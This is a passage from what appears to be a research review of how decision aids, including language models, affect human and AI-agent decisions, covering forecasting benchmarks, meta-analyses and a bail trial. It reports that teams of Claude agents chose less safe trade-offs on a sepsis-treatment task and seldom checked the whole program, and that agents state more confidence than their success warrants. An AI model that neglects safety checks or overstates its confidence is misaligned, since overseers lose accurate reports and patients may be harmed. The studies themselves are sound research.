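Experience could also improve people's use of an aid, if they learn which advice to reject. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 became more wary of a bad adviser only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Professionals may find even clear feedback hard to use. Vinas, Blanco and Matute found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

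There is little evidence from real workplaces. De Jong describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time, although they recognised that it was imperfect. They may have used it selectively, but an expert can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to spot them. In another study, chess players who used AI feedback over a long period improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with it. The players chose how to engage, so the study has the same weakness as the comparison of hint-seekers and answer-copiers. De Jong also notes that research on repeated use has focused on trust and reliance and has not tested whether people can still reason well alone.

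Prompts that ask users to stop and think may become less effective with repeated use. People learn to dismiss repeated security warnings automatically, and de Jong expects them to do the same with a daily request to reflect on the AI's answer.

A workplace could measure selectivity directly by recording how often people follow right and wrong advice. Suppose staff follow 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice in the first month. If the figures are 85% and 35% six months later, staff have become more selective. If they are 95% and 85%, staff have only become more trusting, although their average accuracy may have risen too.

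### Keeping track over months

Forecasts are the easiest decisions to track. Before consulting the aid, each person writes down a probability and the date when the question will be resolved. They then record the aid's advice and their final probability. Once the outcome is known, the Brier score of the first forecast shows how well they do before seeing the advice, and the difference between the first and final scores shows how much the advice helped or hurt.

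Suppose the aid improves the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the change varies from forecast to forecast with a standard deviation of 0.15. A team would need about 440 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which would take ten people making one forecast a week about ten months. People may also take less care over the forecasts they make before seeing the aid, because they know that help is coming.

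Periodic tests without the aid avoid that problem. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out how to run them for people who check work for errors. The cases should be new, with answers that someone has established independently, and should resemble those that staff would face if the aid failed. Where real errors are rare, the organisers can plant some. They also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two:

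$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of good cases wrongly flagged})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good cases has a $d'$ of 1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 40% of good cases has a $d'$ of only 1.09, because much of their higher catch rate comes from flagging more cases overall.

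Small tests will miss a gradual decline. With 100 faulty and 100 good cases, the standard error of $d'$ for the first reviewer is about 0.25. If their false-alarm rate stayed the same, their detection rate would have to fall from 50% to about 24% before the difference between two such tests was statistically significant. An organisation would do better to pool results across many people and several tests.

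An organisation should also record how much unaided practice people get. US rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass a test every year. Gan and Gan argue that better automation can make such rules more important, because it gives an organisation less reason to pay for practice. In one of their simulations, the organisation with the best automatic checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These results depend on assumed rather than measured values, which an organisation could replace with its own test results.

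Some outcomes take years to appear, and early figures can mislead. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, again without a language model, in about 106,000 women. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. The extra cancers may include tumours that would never have caused harm, and the readers could still have missed dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group (ratio 0.88, interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is good evidence that AI did not cause a large rise in missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so whether AI-supported screening saves lives is still unknown.

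## AI agents as the users of decision aids

People's skill can change over months of using an aid, but an AI agent's skill normally stays the same from one task to the next unless its developer retrains it or it keeps a record of past work. This makes agents easier to study, because researchers can give the same model the same question with and without an aid, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

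An aid for an agent is anything that informs or checks a decision that the agent still makes itself:

- A *reasoning template* is a prompt that sets out steps to follow, such as starting from how often similar events have happened.
- A *search tool* finds news or data that the model did not see in training.
- A *critic* is a second model, or another copy of the same one, that looks for faults in a draft.
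- In *deliberation*, several models answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and then answer again.

### The same model with equal computing effort

Decision aids use extra computation, which can improve decisions by itself. In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, one of which reasoned for longer. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256, though the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question with longer reasoning, compared with 4.6 for the other version, on a scale where zero is the average of the bots compared.

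The right baseline is therefore the same model without the aid, using the same amount of computation. If an agent makes a forecast, a critic comments on it, and the agent revises it, that takes three model calls, so a fair comparison would be the median of three independent forecasts. Readers often can't check whether published comparisons meet this standard. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

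*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system with its own search pipeline that clearly beat o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on ForecastBench. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search and how much from extra computing.

Researchers also need to know how much an agent's answers vary by chance. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a test of how misleading news affects LLM forecasters, ran a small model twice on the same questions with the same evidence. Its forecasts differed by an average of 6 percentage points between runs, and 12% of its answers flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five attempts. An agent that changes its forecast after reading advice might therefore have changed it without the advice.

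### Prompts based on good forecasting habits

Templates are the easiest aid to test. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and another 37 prompts each added one idea. Forecasts were compared by Brier score, where lower is better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

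| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | p after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|
| Think in frequencies ("out of 100 similar cases") | −0.014 | 0.77 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 0.77 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 | 0.79 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 0.80 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 | >0.99 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (update a starting probability on evidence) | +0.030 | <0.001 |
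| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 | <0.001 |

No prompt clearly helped in this analysis, and two made forecasts worse. A simpler preregistered analysis found small gains from three prompts, including the first two in the table, but it did not account for many of the forecasts being about the same questions. Prompts that refer to base rates may help a little.

The Bayesian prompt produced bolder forecasts, on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control prompt. But boldness alone doesn't explain the harm, because asking for step-by-step reasoning made forecasts about as bold as the "propose, evaluate and select" prompt did, without making them worse.

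Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the more promising ideas, and added two reasoning models. None of the prompts was significantly better than the control. The only clear effect came from a prompt in which superforecasters told the model to think of related events, estimate the odds of the outcome if each one happened, and combine the results. It worsened the Brier score by 0.023. This method may work for experts but not for a model, which might do each step badly and carry the errors forward.

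The models in these tests are now old and had no access to news, so a template could only reorganise what they had already learned. Later attempts to automate the search for better prompts have had mixed results. At Metaculus, Wilson built a program that wrote 25 prompts, scored them on past questions, and then altered and combined the best five, until it had tested 100. These prompts significantly improved the forecasts of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and moderately improved those of GPT-4.1, but did not help DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models analyse their own forecasting record and rewrite their prompts, but the models did not improve.

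### Different ways to search

Search should help more than a template, because it gives the model facts it lacks. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. The best, with a search model from Perplexity, averaged 3.5 points (interval −2.0 to 9.0), and the next, with the news service AskNews, averaged 3.2 (−0.3 to 6.8). The AskNews bot's interval did not overlap with those of three other bots, but it overlapped with the rest, including that of a bot that did no research.

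The set-ups scored about alike, but the intervals are wide enough to allow for a difference of several points, so search and the choice of provider may still matter. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of several seasons, reports that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 sources on average and the others 1.0, though the winning bots' makers may also have been more careful in other ways. The overview estimates that good scaffolding, the software around a model that handles searches and combines forecasts, is worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

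More news can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent articles improved some forecasts and harmed others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events, or lost track of how the question defined its terms. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rated models' reasoning and found that the models were similar at choosing sources and extracting evidence but very different at combining it. Better search may therefore add little once a model can find the relevant facts.

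### Models that read each other's forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested deliberation on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models in each group of three first made independent forecasts. Each model then read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and could revise its own forecast. The group's forecast was the median.

Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Others contained three copies of one of these models, with each model assigned about a third of the questions. The researchers also gave each group three short packets of background facts. Either every model in the group received all three packets, or each received a different one.

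They scored forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and a confident wrong forecast gets a very high score.

| Group | Background facts | Before deliberation | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | All shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | One packet each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
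| Three copies of one model | All shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | One packet each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

A fall of 0.02 is small, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 61% instead of 60%. The one significant result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level after a standard correction for four tests. Calibration showed no clear change in any condition.

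Deliberation doubled the number of model calls, and the study had no group that used the second round to make fresh independent forecasts. The copies are a partial substitute, since they had the same second round. They did not improve, so a second look is not enough by itself. With shared facts, the two kinds of group differ by 0.04, or about 2.5 standard errors if their errors are unrelated, but with separate facts the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors.

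Schneider and Schramm speculate that copies of a model gain no outside perspective from reading each other's reasoning, because they share the same training and therefore the same mistakes. The experiment can't have properly tested the effect of pooling facts, because the background packets did not clearly improve the forecasts.

A simpler explanation is that weaker models learned from stronger ones. Before deliberation, groups of Gemini copies had a log loss of about 0.64 and groups of Claude copies about 0.44, so Gemini had better forecasts to read only in mixed groups. The Claude groups' 0.44 was also better than the 0.45 to 0.48 that mixed groups reached after deliberation. The Claude groups answered only a third of the questions, which may have been easier, but the result is still a reason to test the best single model before adding deliberation.

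### Larger teams of bots

FutureEval's organisers form teams by combining the bots' separate forecasts, with no deliberation between bots. They use the median for yes-or-no questions. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, this score is 100 times the difference in log loss, so the full team's deficit was about six times as large as the gain from deliberation in the experiment above.

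In the spring, the best bot scored −4.5 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. Metaculus had ranked the bots on a separate set of questions, so the small teams did not benefit from hindsight.

Two things limit a large team. If $n$ forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and each pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging changes the mean squared error as follows:

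$$\text{error of the average} = \text{error of one forecaster} \times \left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, combining three forecasts reduces the error by about 7%, and combining 274 reduces it by just under 10%. Differences in accuracy between bots also limit the benefit. If ten good bots forecast 80% and 264 poor ones forecast 60%, the median is 60%, the same as it would be without the good bots.

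### Agents that review each other's work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested review, a standard safeguard in human teams, on teams of Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient.

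No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, in which each coder wrote part of the program.

Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. This pattern did not hold on a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

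The researchers tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager. Each had an ordinary version and one with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

The most reliable approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete program, notice missed cases and try to fix them. Across all models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

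These scores measure which trade-off a team chose, not how accurate its program was. For example, a program that treated everyone would score 100% on safety. So although the study shows that adding critics doesn't ensure that anyone checks the result as a whole, it doesn't show that review fails to catch ordinary bugs.

### What improves an agent's stated confidence

An agent that works unsupervised needs to recognise when to stop and ask for help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and the stated confidence was higher than the success rate with all three. One proposed reason is that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen instead of looking for faults in it. The confidence ratings were still useful for ranking, so a supervisor who can check only some of an agent's steps should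 start with those the agent rates lowest.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to correct the overconfidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's answers with and without written reasoning. The model's stated confidence was about the same either way. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and by less on unfamiliar kinds of questions. It did so mostly by strengthening an answer the model already favoured. This result doesn't contradict the gains from longer reasoning in FutureEval, which were in forecasting scores and came from other models.

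A critic can help if it has evidence the agent lacks. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) describes a critic that looks up how similar actions turned out in the agent's past work before it estimates the chance that the next step is right. This critic had the best or joint-best calibration error, Brier score and resolution in all twelve combinations of four datasets and three critic models. It also raised success in simulated tasks where an agent could request only a limited number of checks. The records of past outcomes seem to matter most, much as feedback helped the students who argued with GPT-4.5.

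Developers can also train the model itself to be better calibrated. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training made a model uncertain rather than confident when it was wrong, without reducing its accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) similarly trains agents that use tools, rewarding them for calibration as well as correct answers.

### How agents compare with people

Few studies have put people and agents in the same situation. The closest is the test of debates on obscure scientific topics, in which both read arguments for two answers. But the people started out much less accurate than the models, so the results don't show which judged the arguments better.

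Agents can herd. When GPT-4.5 was given market prices, its forecasts matched them almost exactly, as Good Judgment points out. But most of the bots that Dominus examined did worse than the price they were shown, so deferring to it more would have made their forecasts more accurate. The doctors in the first GPT-4 trial also deferred too little to a chatbot that did better than they did.

Agents are more prone than people to making the same errors, because an operator can run a thousand copies of one model. People's errors can also become correlated if they all consult the same model, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

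There is little evidence on how agents respond to wrong advice. In one study, written explanations made LLM readers less likely to notice corrupted forecasts, but the researchers did not give people the same task. Schneider and Schramm report their main results for whole groups, which don't show how often a model gave up a better forecast for a worse one. Researchers could easily adapt their set-up by replacing one of the three forecasts with a wrong one, chosen at random and argued well. They could then give the same material to models and people and count how many of each change their answers.

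## What the pooled experiments show

The experiments described so far differ in their tasks, models and participants, so no single one can show what usually happens when people get help from an AI. A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. One such scale is Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. If unaided people average 60 points, aided people average 65, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10, g is about 0.5.

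In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and will update the averages as new papers appear. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI.

| Hedges' g (95% interval) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aided people compared with unaided people | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
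| Aided people compared with the better of unaided people and the AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found augmentation on average, and neither found synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average aided person ahead of about 70% of unaided people. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the 2026 result is a nearly independent confirmation of the 2024 one.

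The −0.35 comes from 171 effect sizes in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is much less evidence than the 451 experiments behind the 0.53. The comparison is also slightly too strict, because it uses whichever of the person or the AI scored better in the results, and the better scorer is more likely to have been lucky. If the person, the AI and the combination were all equally good, and researchers had 30 independent scores for each, luck alone would produce a g of about −0.1. This bias shrinks as samples grow or as the true gap between person and AI widens, so it is unlikely to explain the whole deficit.

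### The range behind the averages

Chance explains only about 7% of the variation in the 2026 effect sizes for augmentation and 6% for synergy, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. The published intervals imply that true effects vary across experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.8 for augmentation and 0.6 for synergy. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI worsens people's performance in roughly a quarter of experiments, and people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone in slightly more than a quarter. These figures are rough because they give every experiment equal weight, but they show that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular aid.

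The average also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. In the BCG brand case, GPT-4 improved speed and ratings but lowered accuracy. An experiment like that can contribute two positive effect sizes and one negative, so its average may be positive even though the decisions got worse. The search for papers also started partly from reviews of research on education, programming and creative work, so 0.53 is not specific to decision aids.

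### When the AI is stronger than the person

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of the experiments that go with larger or smaller effects. The most important was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the person did better, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but they also showed their largest gain over people alone (g = 0.74).

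In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern of gains over unaided people. Aided people had a wide advantage when the AI was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, beating the unaided person counts as synergy, so the encouraging 0.46 from 2024 has not clearly carried over to generative AI. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because if an unaided group happens to do badly, the AI looks stronger and the aid appears to help more.

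Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what synergy requires. Assume that people keep any answer on which they and the AI already agree. They then beat the AI only if they correct more of its mistakes than they create by rejecting its right answers. An example with invented numbers shows why this gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree with the AI, they keep their own answer two-thirds of the time if it is right and a quarter of the time if it is wrong:

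| | AI right on 70 questions | AI right on 95 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 18 | 3 |
| Only the AI is right | 28 | 38 |
| AI's mistakes that the person corrects | 12 | 2 |
| AI's right answers that the person rejects | 7 | 9.5 |
| Aided person's score | 75 | 87.5 |

The person judges advice equally well in both columns. With advice, they score 5 points above the weaker AI and 7.5 points below the stronger one, although the stronger one raises their score far more. Real users may do worse. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found signs of a "dominance trap", in which people make fewer corrections when the AI has a large advantage.

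### Types of task and ways of sharing the work

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but its confidence interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. One proposed reason is that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

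Splitting the work might therefore help with decisions too. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show a clear effect. With more evidence by 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.005) and better results on synergy (p = 0.031). AI explanations, which had made no clear difference in 2024, were also associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002). Crowdworkers gained less than other participants.

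These are associations, because nobody randomly assigned features to the experiments. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that divide easily, or build better software. The features also overlap. In 2026, the AI alone beat people by a wider margin on decision tasks than on creation tasks, so an apparent effect of task type may be an effect of the AI's strength, or the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their results cannot distinguish these effects.

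They also did not correct for the number of tests. They discuss at least six moderators, and testing each against both outcomes makes 12 tests. A strict correction would then require p to be below about 0.004. The result for explanations would meet that threshold, but neither result for division of labour would.

### Why explanations can look helpful

Experiments that directly compared an aid with and without longer explanations or a full set of comments found no clear benefit. The pooled result can still be correct, because it compares the gain over unaided people in experiments whose AI gave explanations with the gain in other experiments whose AI did not. Suppose explanations have no effect, but 30 of 40 experiments with a strong AI include them, compared with 10 of 40 with a weak AI. If the average gain is 0.7 with the strong AI and 0.3 with the weak one, experiments with explanations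 will average 0.6 and those without will average 0.4.

Explanations could also raise accuracy without helping people judge the advice. Suppose someone is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and uses an AI that is right on 80%, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. If they follow the AI in half of their disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right 70% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow it in 80% of disagreements, they will be right 76% of the time. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 55% to 52%. Explanations that only make people follow the AI more often will therefore look useful in experiments with a good AI and harmful in experiments where researchers plant many wrong answers.

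### How far to trust the pooled figures

In the 2026 data, smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people (p < 0.001), while the corresponding test for synergy was not significant (p = 0.098). The larger gains may have appeared because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, in which case 0.53 is too high, or for innocent reasons, such as small studies giving participants more training. A standard method for estimating missing studies added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not settle whether any are missing. Removing experiments with unusual results changed the augmentation figure from 0.53 to 0.45 and the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20, so both conclusions hold, but the size of the synergy deficit is uncertain.

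The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it excludes preprints, even those with surprising results, until a journal or conference accepts them. Because peer review takes time, the data probably cover few recent models.

AI agents also extracted the numbers, and the checks on their work covered few papers. The researchers themselves reviewed 30 papers at each stage. A second agent checked another 30 at each stage, using a Claude model to avoid sharing the faults of the GPT models that did the original work. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% across all the papers. Random errors would mostly add noise, but a systematic error, such as treating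 slower work as better, could shift the pooled average.

### A study in which people beat the chatbot

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports an exception to the average. It analyses answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people with GPT-4o did better than either. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone was right only 39% of the time.

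People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which copying cannot explain. Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to the conversation, which lets users draw out the model's reasoning and catch its mistakes. They contrast it with an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. Those people improved when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided people on every question it got wrong.

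However, the finding of synergy depends on how researchers test the AI alone. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), who collected the data for *ChatBench*, tried more than one method. A common method makes the model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. Their "free-text" method gives the model the question and the options and lets it answer as it likes, much as it would for a user. With free text, GPT-4o alone did significantly better on the maths questions than people using it, and Llama alone did about as well as its users.

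The two models' solo scores differed by 25 points with free text and by 32 points in Riedl and Weidmann's figures, so the two papers do not seem to use the same baseline. The choice of baseline also affects the result for "unsolvable" questions, because a model may fail a question when it must reply at once but solve it when a user lets it show its working. On maths at least, the advantage over GPT-4o disappears when GPT-4o can answer in free text.

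### Combining judgements without giving advice

An AI can also contribute to a decision without advising anyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple procedure:

1. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Nobody sees the machine's answer before deciding, so nobody can rely on it too much or too little. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and a machine. If each person is right with probability $h$, the machine with probability $m$, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

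$$\text{accuracy} = h^2 + 2hm(1-h)$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, the tree is right 80.5% of the time, which is better than the machine alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). The tree needs 1.4 people per decision on average, while the three-person vote needs 2.4 if the third person votes only to break a tie. But the tree does worse than the machine alone if the machine is right more than about 84% of the time.

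Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and machine judgements on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The tree beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it did worse than the machine alone in all six, partly because people and machines tended to make the same mistakes. The tree is therefore most useful where a person has to approve every decision.

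The researchers recombined old judgements rather than asking anyone to break a tie. Someone asked to do so might guess that the machine and a colleague had disagreed, and decide differently as a result. Only one of the six machines was an LLM.

### When the outcome depends on the decision

All of these comparisons need a known answer for every case, but many real decisions don't provide one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives the example of a loan officer who turns down an applicant. Nobody then learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

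*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) showed how a trial can still compare all three conditions. It used 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge either required cash bail or released the person without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history (not an LLM).

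The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to commit an offence, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. Only the first kind is visible. But random assignment means that the share of people who would not offend if released is about the same in both groups. If 20 fewer of them are released in one group, 20 more must have received unnecessary bail. With invented numbers for 1,000 cases in each group:

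| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 150 | 135 | 15 fewer |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 580 | 20 more |

In this example, the score prevents 15 offences but leads to five more mistakes overall. If an unnecessary bail order counts half as much as an offence, the score is worth using. The difference in total mistakes between the groups is known, although the total for each group is not.

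The AI alone is harder to assess, because it never made the decision. The outcome shows which was right when the AI recommends bail and the judge releases the person, but not when the AI recommends release and the judge requires bail. This second kind of disagreement occurred in about 9% of the cases in which the judge was not given the AI's score. Either the judge or the AI must be right in each of these cases, so assuming first that all of these people would have offended if released, and then that none would, gives a lower and an upper limit for the difference in error rates. Using both halves of the trial narrows that range.

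The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the decisions were not clearly better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. When both kinds of mistake were counted, the judge was clearly better than the score only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, they looked only at violent offences and found that the judge was better whenever that ratio was above 0.35. Llama 3, given the same facts about each person as the score, was also harsher than the judge.

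These results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, in a single county. The judge saw the score in some cases but not others, and may have applied what they learned in one case to later ones. The method's main advantage is that it can assess an AI that took no part in the trial. Researchers could run a current model on the same records and estimate limits on its error rate relative to the judge's, without letting it decide anyone's bail.
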